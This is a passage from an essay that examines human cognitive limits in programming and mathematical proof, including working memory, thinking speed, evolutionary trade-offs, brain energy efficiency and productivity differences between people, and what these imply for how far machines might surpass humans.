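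People also design new tasks to suit themselves. Ivanova and colleagues observe that Python and ScratchJr put readability for humans ahead of efficiency for the machine. Few people would now write a large program in the numerical codes a processor executes, because they find it too hard. People are good at Python partly because of how they designed it, and a different kind of mind might do better with languages that no human could follow.

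Selection improved the brain's old learning system on the problems our ancestors had, which does not necessarily make it good for every purpose. Programming and proof often require people to keep ten arbitrary symbols exactly in mind, and few of our ancestors' problems did.

### About four things at once

In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded from a review of experiments that young adults hold about four items in working memory on average when they can neither repeat the items to themselves nor group them. George Miller's better-known figure of seven, from 1956, allows for both repeating and grouping. Some researchers doubt that there is a fixed limit on the number of items. In *Changing concepts of working memory* (2014), Wei Ji Ma, Masud Husain and Paul Bays discuss evidence that people spread a limited resource over everything they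 are holding, so that each item becomes less precise as the number grows. An imprecise memory works reasonably well for colours, but a programmer who remembers a variable's value as "about 26" will usually get a wrong answer.

Relating items is harder than holding them in mind. Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on others. For example, how much people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones might depend on the flavour, and the effect of flavour on that preference might differ between iced and plain cakes. Accuracy and speed fell sharply between three interacting variables and four, and with five variables, people did no better than chance. The researchers chose problems that people could not easily split into smaller ones, so the result gives a limit on what someone can grasp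 at once.

A short loop is enough to reach these limits:

```
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
repeat 4 times:
    a, b, c = b, c, a*b + c
```

On each pass, *a* takes the old value of *b*, *b* takes the old value of *c*, and *c* becomes the old *a* times the old *b* plus the old *c*.

| Pass | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a* × *b* | New *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
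| 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 26 | 55 | 81 |

Someone doing this in their head starts the third pass holding four items: the values 3, 5 and 11, and the pass number. The product, 15, makes five. They can forget the 3 once they have the product, but they have to remember the 5 and the 11 through the addition, because these become the next *a* and *b*. With one more variable, they would be holding at least five items throughout. A processor runs the same loop without difficulty because it stores each value in a separate place and doesn't lose any while it calculates.

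Proofs cause a different kind of trouble, because their variables depend on one another. Take a standard theorem about continuous functions, whose values change only a little when *x* changes a little. Suppose a sequence of continuous functions *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on approaches a function *f* uniformly. That means that for any margin of error, some *f*ₙ is within that margin of *f* at every *x* at once. Then *f* is also continuous at any point *a*, and the proof takes four steps:

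1. Let someone choose a margin ε, as small as they like.
2. Choose *n* so that *f*ₙ is within ε/3 of *f* everywhere. This *n* depends on ε.
3. Since *f*ₙ is continuous, choose a distance δ so that *f*ₙ(*x*) is within ε/3 of *f*ₙ(*a*) whenever *x* is within δ of *a*. This δ depends on ε, *n* and *a*.
4. Take any *x* within δ of *a*. Going from *f*(*x*) to *f*ₙ(*x*), then to *f*ₙ(*a*), then to *f*(*a*) involves three changes, each smaller than ε/3, so *f*(*x*) is within ε of *f*(*a*).

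By the last step the reader is dealing with ε, *n*, δ, *a* and *x*, along with three inequalities. The dependence of δ on ε, *n* and *a* alone relates four variables, which is where Halford's participants began to struggle. The order of the choices also matters. If the functions approach *f* only at each point separately, *n* depends on *x*, but *n* has to be chosen in step 2, before *x* is, so the proof fails. The theorem is also false in this case, as the functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on show. Each is continuous from 0 to 1, but they approach a function that is 0 below 1 and 1 at 1.

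Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a version of this theorem in 1821 without the word "uniformly" or anything clearly equivalent. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that it had exceptions, but George Stokes and Philipp Seidel identified the missing condition only in the late 1840s. Historians still argue about what Cauchy meant, but on the usual reading, Europe's leading mathematicians took a quarter of a century to sort out a mistake about the order of two choices in a very short proof. A small working memory may have contributed, but so did the lack of a notation that showed which quantity depended on which.

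### The chimpanzee who remembered numerals

If another ape had better working memory than humans, it would be easier to blame our small capacity on evolutionary bad luck. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu seemed to have better working memory than university students. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen, white squares then covered them, and the task was to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed visible for about two-thirds of a second, Ayumu and the students both got roughly 80% of trials right. At about a fifth of a second, Ayumu's score hardly changed, but the students' fell to about 40%.

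Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people extensive practice, and they matched Ayumu's accuracy at the shortest exposure. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) got a similar result with trained students. The original gap therefore seems to have been mostly a difference in training, which would mean the first students' scores understated what people can do with practice.

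With practice, a chimpanzee and a human can both remember about five numerals after a glance, although the human brain is about three times as large. If this task measures the working memory that people use for reasoning, its capacity has barely grown since the two lineages separated, and human mathematics must depend on other improvements. That assumption is quite uncertain, because remembering a brief image may have little to do with holding a program's variables in mind.

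### How fast people think

Zheng and Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at about ten bits per second, and this limit also applies to thought, at least when the task is mostly mental. Their example is people who look at a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 65 bits, and the fastest competitors memorise one in about five and a half seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection about unconscious movement matters less here, because programming and proof are deliberate.

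For research, the more serious problem is that the estimate counts only output. English text carries roughly one bit per character. If code is similar and a line has 40 characters, a 10,000-line program contains about 400,000 bits, which a person could deliver in about 11 hours at ten bits per second. Most programmers would need months to produce that much working code. They spend nearly all of that time deciding what to write, and the designs they consider and reject do not appear in the output. Thinking faster could therefore save a programmer months, while expressing thoughts faster would save very little time.

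*Reasoning with programs in replay* (Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how fast the brain steps through a program. Participants trained for two days on a set of operations, such as changing a cartoon face's hat or choosing the next step according to its shape. On the third day, they had up to 20 seconds to run new programs of three or four operations in their heads. Longer programs took more time and led to more mistakes. On the trials that people got right, magnetic recordings of brain activity showed the steps of a program replaying in order, about 80 milliseconds apart. At that speed, the brain could run through four steps in about a quarter of a second. The researchers think the brain uses these fast sequences to try out partial solutions, so one correct answer may require many of them.

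Zheng and Meister also observe that people seem to follow only one line of deliberate thought at a time, although their senses process huge numbers of signals in parallel. A mathematician with six possible approaches to a proof has to try them one by one or share them with colleagues.

### Chunks, notation and paper

People do far better than a working memory of four items would suggest, because one item can be a chunk, a familiar pattern that holds a lot of information but takes up only one place. Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained a student, Steve Faloon, to repeat back lists of digits. After about 230 hours of practice, his limit had risen from 7 digits to 79 (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, 1980). Faloon was a keen runner and had learned to treat groups of digits as running times. His limit for letters was still about six, so the store itself had not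 grown.

Programmers and mathematicians have their own chunks. Katherine McKeithen and colleagues (1981) found that expert programmers remembered a program much better than beginners did, but lost that advantage when the lines were in a random order. To an experienced programmer, a loop that adds each number to a running total is a single idea, "sum the list". Mathematicians call the proof above an ε/3 argument, and many could rebuild it from the name alone. Brain imaging offers some support. *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code* found that the better people were at sorting programs by function, the more clearly their brain activity distinguished the categories. Practice could have caused this, or people who already had clearer patterns might have become better programmers.

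Chunks can even replace a physical tool. *Sequential Neural Processes in Abacus Mental Addition* describes an expert who, after years of training with an abacus, adds long numbers without one. The expert used the usual brain regions for mental arithmetic, but also more of the regions that deal with vision and movement, which suggests a different strategy from ordinary calculation.

Notation helps by making relationships visible. In modern logic, uniform and pointwise convergence differ only in the order of two symbols, meaning "for every *x*" and "there is an *n*". A student can now spot in a few seconds the kind of mistake that held up Cauchy's contemporaries. Functions in programming reduce the load on memory, since a programmer can use one without remembering how it works.

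Paper can hold what working memory cannot. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by the school method takes 64 single-digit products, but with a pencil nobody has to keep more than a couple of digits and a carry in mind. The table above makes the loop just as easy. When Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, he analysed how a person with a limited memory calculates on paper, and argued that a simple machine could do the same work. With enough paper and time, a person can also follow the machine's rules by hand and carry out any calculation that it can. In that sense, a working memory of four items slows people down but does not put any proof or program permanently out of reach.

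Someone who reads one line of code per second would need seven working weeks to read a million lines, and would have forgotten much of the beginning by the end. Erdil points out that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three hours just to read them. Chunks take years to build, and they help least with the unfamiliar ideas that research is supposed to produce.

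Paper also does little for problems that people have to see as a whole. Halford's participants had the graphs in front of them and still failed with five interacting variables, so they didn't fail for lack of storage. People can sometimes break such a problem into smaller ones, but finding the right way to do so may be the hardest part. Existing mathematics is a poor guide to how often people can do this, because it consists mainly of results that they managed to break into pieces they could handle.

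## If more intelligence is useful, why did humans not evolve it?

A mathematician who could keep ten items in mind instead of about four would probably find proofs easier. A larger working memory would also have helped with much older tasks, such as making tools and planning a hunt, and selection had millions of years to enlarge it. Human working memory may still be this small because a larger one would have done people more harm than good.

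Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this suspicion into a test for drugs, genetic changes and other ways to improve a healthy person. In this test, the evolutionary optimality challenge, whoever proposes an improvement should first ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If the proposal cannot meet the challenge, they expect it to have a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed so that a different trade-off is now better (changed trade-offs), people may want something other than the most offspring (value discordance), or selection may have had no way to produce the improvement (evolutionary restrictions).

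They designed the test for people, but it also helps us judge how far another kind of mind could surpass a brain. Each good answer identifies something that limited natural selection, and we can then check whether it would also limit an engineer.

### Three explanations for a small working memory

The biggest change in conditions is the food supply. Suppose a larger working memory required the brain to use 10% more energy, a hypothetical figure. That is 2 watts, or about 41 kilocalories a day, less than half a banana. An office worker would hardly notice, but a forager would have had to find an extra 15,000 kilocalories a year, roughly the energy in two kilograms of body fat, and in a bad season that could have affected whether they survived.

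People also need their minds for different things now. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that our ancestors had to stay alert for predators and had little use for shutting out the world to concentrate. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), which updates the argument, suggests that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve ability in formal mathematics, perhaps by taking cortex from smell or landmark navigation. The paper's reason is that selection has favoured learning in general but hardly mathematics in particular. Nobody has tested this, though Amalric and Dehaene found weaker responses to faces in mathematicians, which is the kind of trade-off it predicts.

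Even in the conditions in which humans evolved, the brain that was best for having children need not have been the best for proving theorems. If a larger working memory made people so absorbed in problems that they had 2% fewer children, selection would have removed it, though a mathematician might still want it. Bostrom and Sandberg use mathematical ability as an example of this difference, but warn that if selection removed an improvement, the improvement must have reduced the number of surviving offspring somehow. Someone who doesn't know how has no reason to think the side effect was harmless, because it might have been something like epilepsy.

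Selection may also have had no way to build a larger working memory. Cells cannot make silicon chips, however useful chips might be. Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, as it may have with the human appendix. People might be better off without an appendix, since an infected one can kill. But a slightly smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection cannot remove it in small steps. Working memory could be stuck in a similar way. Neurons seem to hold an item as a pattern of activity, and similar patterns interfere with each other, whereas a computer stores each value at its own address. Evolving a brain that stores items at addresses might take many changes at once, each useless without the others.

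Time also limits evolution. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a variant that gives its bearers 0.1% more surviving offspring takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 to half of the population. (They call the variant recessive, but the figure fits one that helps even in a single copy. A recessive variant would take far longer.) A variant with a 10% advantage would take 92 generations. Variants that slightly improve working memory could therefore still be spreading.

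All of these explanations are plausible for working memory, and no experiment has distinguished between them. Its small capacity is therefore weak evidence that a larger one would be harmful.

### When more focus or more memory makes things worse

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig tried to supply such evidence in 2011. They reject the assumption that more of a mental ability is always better and describe two kinds of trade-off that could have stopped selection from improving human mental abilities further.

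One kind arises within a single task. Someone working on a hard problem has to decide when to abandon an approach. If *F*(*t*) is the progress made after *t* hours on one approach, and moving to another approach costs *T* hours, the average rate of progress is

*F*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with *F*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.6*t*), a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, and *T* = 5. They measure time in seconds, but hours suit a proof better. The rate is highest for someone who gives up after 2.9 hours. It is 28% lower for someone who gives up after one hour and 36% lower for someone who persists for ten. Performance plotted against persistence therefore forms an inverted U. A drug that increases focus should improve the performance of people who give up too soon and worsen that of people already near the peak.

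The experiments they cite fit this. Modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved test performance only in people with lower IQs. On a word-association task, amphetamine raised weak performers' scores and lowered strong performers' scores. Later results are fairly consistent with this. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined many trials in healthy adults and found that modafinil and methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and that amphetamine had no measurable effect. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults each of these drugs and a placebo on different days, and asked them to solve knapsack problems, which involve picking the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked harder but chose their moves less well. Those who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on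 methylphenidate.

These results suggest that typical people persist for about the right length of time on typical tasks. But the best time to give up depends on the task. If progress on a proof is ten times slower (0.06 instead of 0.6 in the formula), the best time to give up is after 11.4 hours, and someone who still gives up after 2.9 hours makes progress at only two-thirds of the best possible rate. The curve *F* is also an input to the model. A better mathematician has a steeper curve, making faster progress on every approach, and the argument sets no limit on how steep it could be.

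The other kind of trade-off is between abilities. Suppose memory and alertness draw on the same resource, with diminishing returns to each. At the best balance, a little more of the resource is worth the same in either use, so moving a large amount from alertness to memory does more harm than good overall. Hills and Hertwig expect improvements to a well-balanced mind to have side effects of this sort.

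The examples of greater mental ability having drawbacks vary widely in quality. The Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevskii could recall enormous lists but complained that faces changed too much for him to remember them, but he is a single case. Another example comes from experiments in which people repeat words played into one ear while their own name is played into the other. In the original experiment, 20% of people with a large working memory noticed their name, compared with 65% of those with a small one. But the experimenters had told everyone to ignore that ear, so missing the name also meant doing the task well. The weakest example is a 2006 hypothesis that the variants behind Tay–Sachs and related diseases became common among Ashkenazi Jews because carriers were more intelligent. Nobody has shown that carriers are more intelligent, and chance in a small founding population can explain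 how common the variants are. Better evidence comes from mice that geneticists engineered in 1999, which learned and remembered better than normal mice. Other researchers later found that the engineered mice were also more sensitive to lasting pain.

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at nearly all others, which is some evidence against strong trade-offs between mental abilities. Genetic data look similar. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) found that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with lower risks of schizophrenia, ADHD and Alzheimer's disease, although also with a higher risk of autism. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because some people may have healthier brains all round, which would hide a trade-off that every brain faces. In the same way, rich households have both bigger houses and better cars than poor ones, although every household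 has to choose how to divide its money.

### What a bigger or denser brain would cost

The physical drawbacks of a better brain are easier to measure. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy. In newborns the share is about 60%, according to Bostrom and Sandberg, and mother and child compete for the food that supplies it. Brain size roughly tripled over the three million years before modern humans appeared, but skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show it had reached the modern range by about 300,000 years ago. We would expect growth to stop if the drawbacks of a larger brain had caught up with the benefits.

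Birth may also have limited brain size. On the traditional account, which the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named the obstetrical dilemma in 1960, a pelvis wide enough for a larger head would make walking less efficient. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) disputed this, arguing that birth comes when the foetus is about to need more energy than its mother's metabolism can supply, and that a pelvis about three centimetres wider would be enough to deliver a baby with a brain as mature as a newborn chimpanzee's. Anna Warrener and colleagues (2015) then found that people with wider hips use no more energy to walk or run. Defenders of a mechanical limit now rely more on the pelvic floor, which has to hold up the organs of an upright animal and would sag across a wider opening.

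Birth limits the size of a newborn's brain, which is less than a third of its adult size. Humans could have evolved more brain growth after birth, though this would have made childhood longer and more dangerous. So the birth canal alone cannot explain why adult brains stopped getting larger as humans evolved.

The limits on neurons are harder to escape. Thinner nerve fibres would let more neurons fit into the same space, closer together. But neurons produce their signals with ion channels, tiny valves in the cell membrane that heat can open at random, and a thin fibre has too few of them for the errors to cancel out. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes calculations by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin showing that fibres become impossibly noisy at about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already fire by accident about six times a second,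 and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster.

Evolution has got around such limits before. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, but in primates they hardly grow. A limit on intelligence estimated from rodents alone would have been far too low, because a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, while the human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms.

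Laughlin expects diminishing returns and doubts that there is a hard limit. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth sees a stronger sign that selection has already optimized brains. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, yet all of them use similar circuits for vision, smell and navigation, which suggests that each lineage reached the same best solution. That inference is reasonable for vision, which has been useful to all these animals for hundreds of millions of years, but no lineage has faced selection for proving theorems. Evidence that better wiring makes people more intelligent has also weakened. A 2009 study reported in Scientific American found higher IQs in people with more direct communication between brain regions, but it had only 19 participants, and Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues (2018) found no such relation in about 1,100.

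### Is the brain as efficient as a computer can be?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brain-like computing, applied this kind of reasoning to machines. If computers could eventually be a million times as efficient as brains, then machines that had just matched people could go on to improve a millionfold, perhaps very suddenly. If the brain is close to the limit, machines will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that it is close, in these steps:

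1. Erasing one bit takes at least Landauer's limit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt.) Erasing it reliably takes more: 0.1 electronvolts for a 1% error rate, and about 1 for almost no errors.
2. A wire acts like a chain of segments about a nanometre long, and every bit pays this price again at each segment. The brain's wiring then needs between 0.1 watts and 1 watt.
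3. A synapse in effect multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. Doing this to a precision of 8 bits takes about 100,000 charged particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.
4. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.
5. A similar network that ran a thousand times as fast would need about 10 kilowatts. The brain's slowness is therefore a sensible way to use a small energy budget.

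Cannell makes a similar case for the brain's circuits. People can recognise a complex picture in 0.1 to 1 second. At ten milliseconds per step, that is only enough time for a dozen to a hundred steps, so the circuits for vision seem to waste very few steps.

For proof and programming, Cannell's exceptions matter more than any of these steps. In one footnote he says there is a "quite strong" case that brains are inefficient at recent tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. In another he excludes from his argument the methods that people learn and use to discover new theories. Because the argument is about old abilities, it could be correct and still allow a very large lead over humans at novel symbolic tasks.

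The physics has not held up well. In 2023 one of Cannell's admirers offered a prize for checking it. A contestant called DaemonicSigil argued in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, and that a digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000. Cannell replied that only exotic machines could avoid these energy requirements, and that he meant conventional computers. But another contestant, spxtr, found a counterexample in ordinary coaxial cable. Sending data down 100 metres of it loses about 0.06 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell had put the minimum at about 10. The cable is more than two centimetres thick, too thick to wire a chip, but it shows that Cannell's figure is an engineering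 estimate and not a law of physics. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser reports becoming much more sceptical and judges Cannell's model of wires likely to be invalid.

A more conventional calculation gives his conclusion some support. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy that ordinary chips lose in switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current. They estimate that such chips could reach 4.7 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per joule, about 200 times the 2023 level. On Erdil's estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, a 20-watt brain performs between 5 × 10¹² and 5 × 10¹⁴ per joule. If an operation is worth the same in a chip as in a brain, ordinary chips could become roughly 10 to 1,000 times as efficient as the brain. That is much more room for improvement than Cannell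 allows, but far less than a factor of a million. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) likewise concludes that a mass-market device equal to a brain is physically possible, but that far exceeding human performance on conventional computers would take a lot of energy.

Energy may be cheap enough for this not to matter. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, prizewinner Steven Byrnes argued that a server with human-level ability could use 1,000 times the power of a brain, or 20 kilowatts, and still cost less in electricity than the minimum wage. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost three dollars an hour. Cannell largely agreed, but pointed out that the world's power supply, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million such machines. The world had about nine million full-time researchers in 2018,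 so this limit would still allow a very large research workforce.

A brain can also have efficient parts but be inefficient as a whole, as it is at mental multiplication. Sandberg's example in *Energetics of the brain and AI* is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. A person has to do each step separately and deliberately, while an enormous amount of their brain activity does no sorting. Sorting this way would be wasteful even if every synapse worked near the physical limit, so Cannell's argument cannot show how efficiently people prove things.

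### Which constraints apply to a machine?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Cannell much as Carlsmith did, arguing that engineers do not face all of the brain's constraints. Wentworth added that escaping just one could let a machine get far ahead, so it matters which ones a machine escapes.

The price and supply of energy limit machines, but at a level far above the 20 watts a brain uses. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. If its chips needed 1,000 times a brain's power to do the same work, it could do the work of 50,000 brains.

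A data centre can be far larger than a skull. Signals have further to travel in a larger system, but light in an optical fibre crosses a 500-metre site in about 2.5 microseconds, while the fastest nerve signals take about a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of brain. Heat is a bigger problem than delay, and Cannell notes that engineers have to keep chips flat to cool them. But they can pump in cold liquid, whereas a brain's coolant is blood at body temperature.

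Wiring also constrains machines, perhaps more than it constrains brains. Ho and colleagues think charging wires now probably accounts for most of the energy chips use when they switch. A brain stores the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it, but a graphics chip has to fetch most of its connection strengths from separate memory. Cannell estimates that fetching as many strengths as a brain has connections, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. Engineers reduce the energy needed per task by using each fetched strength for many tasks at once. This helps when a data centre runs thousands of copies of the same system, but hardly at all when it runs only one.

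A mathematician has perhaps 40 working years. Someone who took in five words a second, day and night, would need 64 years to reach ten billion words. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a thousand times as much. Language models have needed so much text partly because they learn less from each word than people do, so a shortage of good data may limit them as a short life limits people.

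Each new mathematician also has to learn the subject from the beginning, which takes about 25 years from birth, and most of what they know is lost when they die. Training a large AI model is slow and expensive too, but a company needs to do it only once. If a model has a trillion connection strengths, each stored in one byte, a 100-gigabit-per-second link can copy it in 80 seconds.

Colleagues have to talk or write to share what they know. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and the same link carries more than two billion times as much. The extra capacity helps only if the receiver can use what arrives. A list of one mathematician's synapse strengths would be useless to another, because no two brains have the same wiring. Copies of one AI model have the same wiring and could exchange their internal states directly, but AI agents usually write to each other in ordinary text, which gives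 up most of this advantage.

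## What do differences between people say about unused room?

Some programmers and mathematicians get far more done than their colleagues. Erdil treats such differences as a clue to how well natural selection has optimised an ability. Selection removes inferior versions of a trait, so people should differ little in traits that have been under strong selection for a long time. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's for genetic reasons, but Erdil thinks one person could easily be ten times as productive as another in mathematical research. If so, selection has done little to optimise research ability. Erdil says much the same about programming, where the gap between typical programmers and the best is also substantial.

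The argument would also explain why people misjudge difficulty. They call a task easy if everyone does it about equally well, so controlling one's muscles seems easier than chess. Erdil presents the size of the gap between people as one signal among many, and only when those people have had the same amount of training.

Selection doesn't always make individuals alike. The geneticist David Houle (1992) found that animals differ more, relative to the average, in traits closely tied to reproduction than in body measurements. Fruit flies, for example, have larger genetic differences in how many eggs they lay than in wing length, even though selection almost certainly acts on egg-laying.

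### How much do programmers differ?

The best-known figure for differences between programmers is a 28 to 1 ratio in debugging time. It comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), in which Sackman, Erikson and Grant tested whether programmers debug faster at a terminal or by handing in a job and waiting two hours for the result. Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic expressions and one to find the way through a maze. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6.

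Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, points out that this ratio mixes people working at a terminal with people handing in jobs. Within either group the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three people wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, instead of the recommended language. Without them, the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1. A fourth person learned the recommended language just for the experiment. The recorded hours also included waiting time, which made people who handed in many jobs look slower. Much of the gap therefore came from differences in tools and working conditions.

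Prechelt then collected working times for 614 people from 61 experiments. A typical member of the slower half took about twice as long as a typical member of the faster half, and the slowest quarter usually took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. These figures may be too low, because many participants were students with similar backgrounds, and some people saved time by handing in worse work.

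The size of the gap between programmers depends heavily on which ones are compared. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) describes a later experiment in which the slowest Java programmer took 17 times as long as the fastest. The time at the 90th percentile was only 3.7 times the median, and the time at the 75th percentile was 2.55 times that at the 25th. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls tenfold differences between equally experienced programmers one of the most replicated results in software engineering. A tenfold difference is plausible between the best and worst in a group, but much too high for two programmers picked at random.

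The largest data set in Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* covers 494 developers who all did the same ten tasks. After adjusting for task difficulty, about 37% of the variation in productivity was between the same developer's results on different tasks, and the rest was lasting differences between developers. On Jørgensen's figures, these lasting differences have an SD of 0.47 on a natural-log scale, so a developer 1 SD above average is about 1.6 times as fast as a typical one, and a developer 3 SD above average is about four times as fast.

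The same figures show that the ratio of best to worst is a poor measure, because it grows with the number of people compared. If we include the variation within each developer, the SD is 0.59, and the fastest of twelve people will typically be about 7 times as fast as the slowest. With 500 people from the same population, the ratio will be about 36.

Comparisons of working times leave out people who cannot do a task at all, yet on a hard enough task people differ mainly in whether they can do it. Jørgensen also analysed a study in which 100 professionals attempted five short tasks. Only 15 produced an acceptable solution to the hardest, and those 15 differed very little in speed. Gaps between people can also be wider in real jobs than in experiments. Jørgensen cites a company where one of almost 200 programmers completed 8.3% of the tasks over 12 years, about 16 times an equal share, though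 not everyone worked on the system full time.

### Modest advantages multiply

Researchers' output is more uneven than programmers' working times. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) quotes a common claim that the top 10% of scientists receive five times as many citations as the other 90%, but says people often oversell such figures. Differences in past success are usually larger than the differences anyone could have predicted.

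William Shockley offered an explanation in 1957 for why some researchers publish so much more than others. Shockley had shared a Nobel prize for the transistor and, as *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* recounts, later turned to eugenics. The explanation needs no assumptions about genes. To publish a paper, a researcher has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write it up well, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. If a failure at any step ruins the paper, output is roughly the product of eight factors:

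*P* = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*₈

Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight steps will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). If the eight factors vary independently, the logarithm of output is a sum of eight independent terms, so output roughly follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very productive people. Jørgensen found that this distribution fitted most of the tasks in the largest data set. Eight independent factors, each with an SD of only about 18%, would produce all of the lasting difference between those developers.

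This weakens Erdil's comparison. Metabolic efficiency is a single physical quantity, but research output combines many abilities, and people may differ only modestly in each. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared people near the top and bottom of every thousand on abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed and the number of digits they could remember. The ratio between them was seldom more than three to one. Tenfold differences in research output could therefore arise even if selection had optimised each ability fairly well.

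But multiplication also increases the possible room for improvement. If the best researcher could still become 50% better at each of Shockley's eight steps, their output could rise 26-fold. We can't tell from the spread between researchers whether that 50% improvement is possible.

### Talent, training and luck

Some of the difference between researchers is due to luck. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they write. They could explain careers well by multiplying a lasting personal factor by a random factor for each paper.

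Opportunity matters too. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) studied young Dutch researchers who applied for the same grant. Those who narrowly won it received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed it, although reviewers had given the two groups almost the same scores. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020) followed contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those from low-income countries later published about a third fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same scores.

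Testing people in childhood at least rules out professional training and early success as causes of their scores. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, tested American children at about 13 and followed the high scorers into middle age. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, considers it some of the best evidence that test scores remain informative at the top of the range. Everyone in the study was in roughly the top 1%, but the highest scorers were much more likely than the lowest to earn a doctorate, publish research, file a patent or gain tenure at a research university. That is hard to explain if extra ability stops being useful above some threshold.

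The study is weaker evidence about how much better the highest scorers were. Universities give tenure to whoever seems best, even by a small margin, so a slight difference in ability could produce a large difference in careers. High scores at 13 can also come from good teaching at home and lead to better teaching later.

Twin and adoption studies help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. In the studies Hsu collects, the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlated at 0.77, while those of unrelated children adopted into the same family correlated at 0.05. So among people with reasonably good childhoods, genes explain a large part of the differences in test scores. They may explain less of the differences in research output, which also depends on luck and opportunity.

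### Why useful abilities still vary

Genes can cause large differences between people in an ability even if selection has been working on it for a very long time. Selection removes harmful variants, but mutation keeps adding new ones. Each child has about 70 mutations that neither parent had. Most have no effect, but a few do slight damage.

Suppose mutation damages a particular place in the genome at a rate *u* per generation, and each damaged copy lowers its bearer's number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*. Damaged copies become more common until selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them, which happens at a frequency of about *u*/*s*. If *u* is one in 100 million and *s* is 0.1%, one copy in 100,000 is damaged. If a million places can suffer such damage, the average person, who has two copies of each place, carries 20 damaged copies. Geneticists call the resulting loss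 of fitness mutation load.

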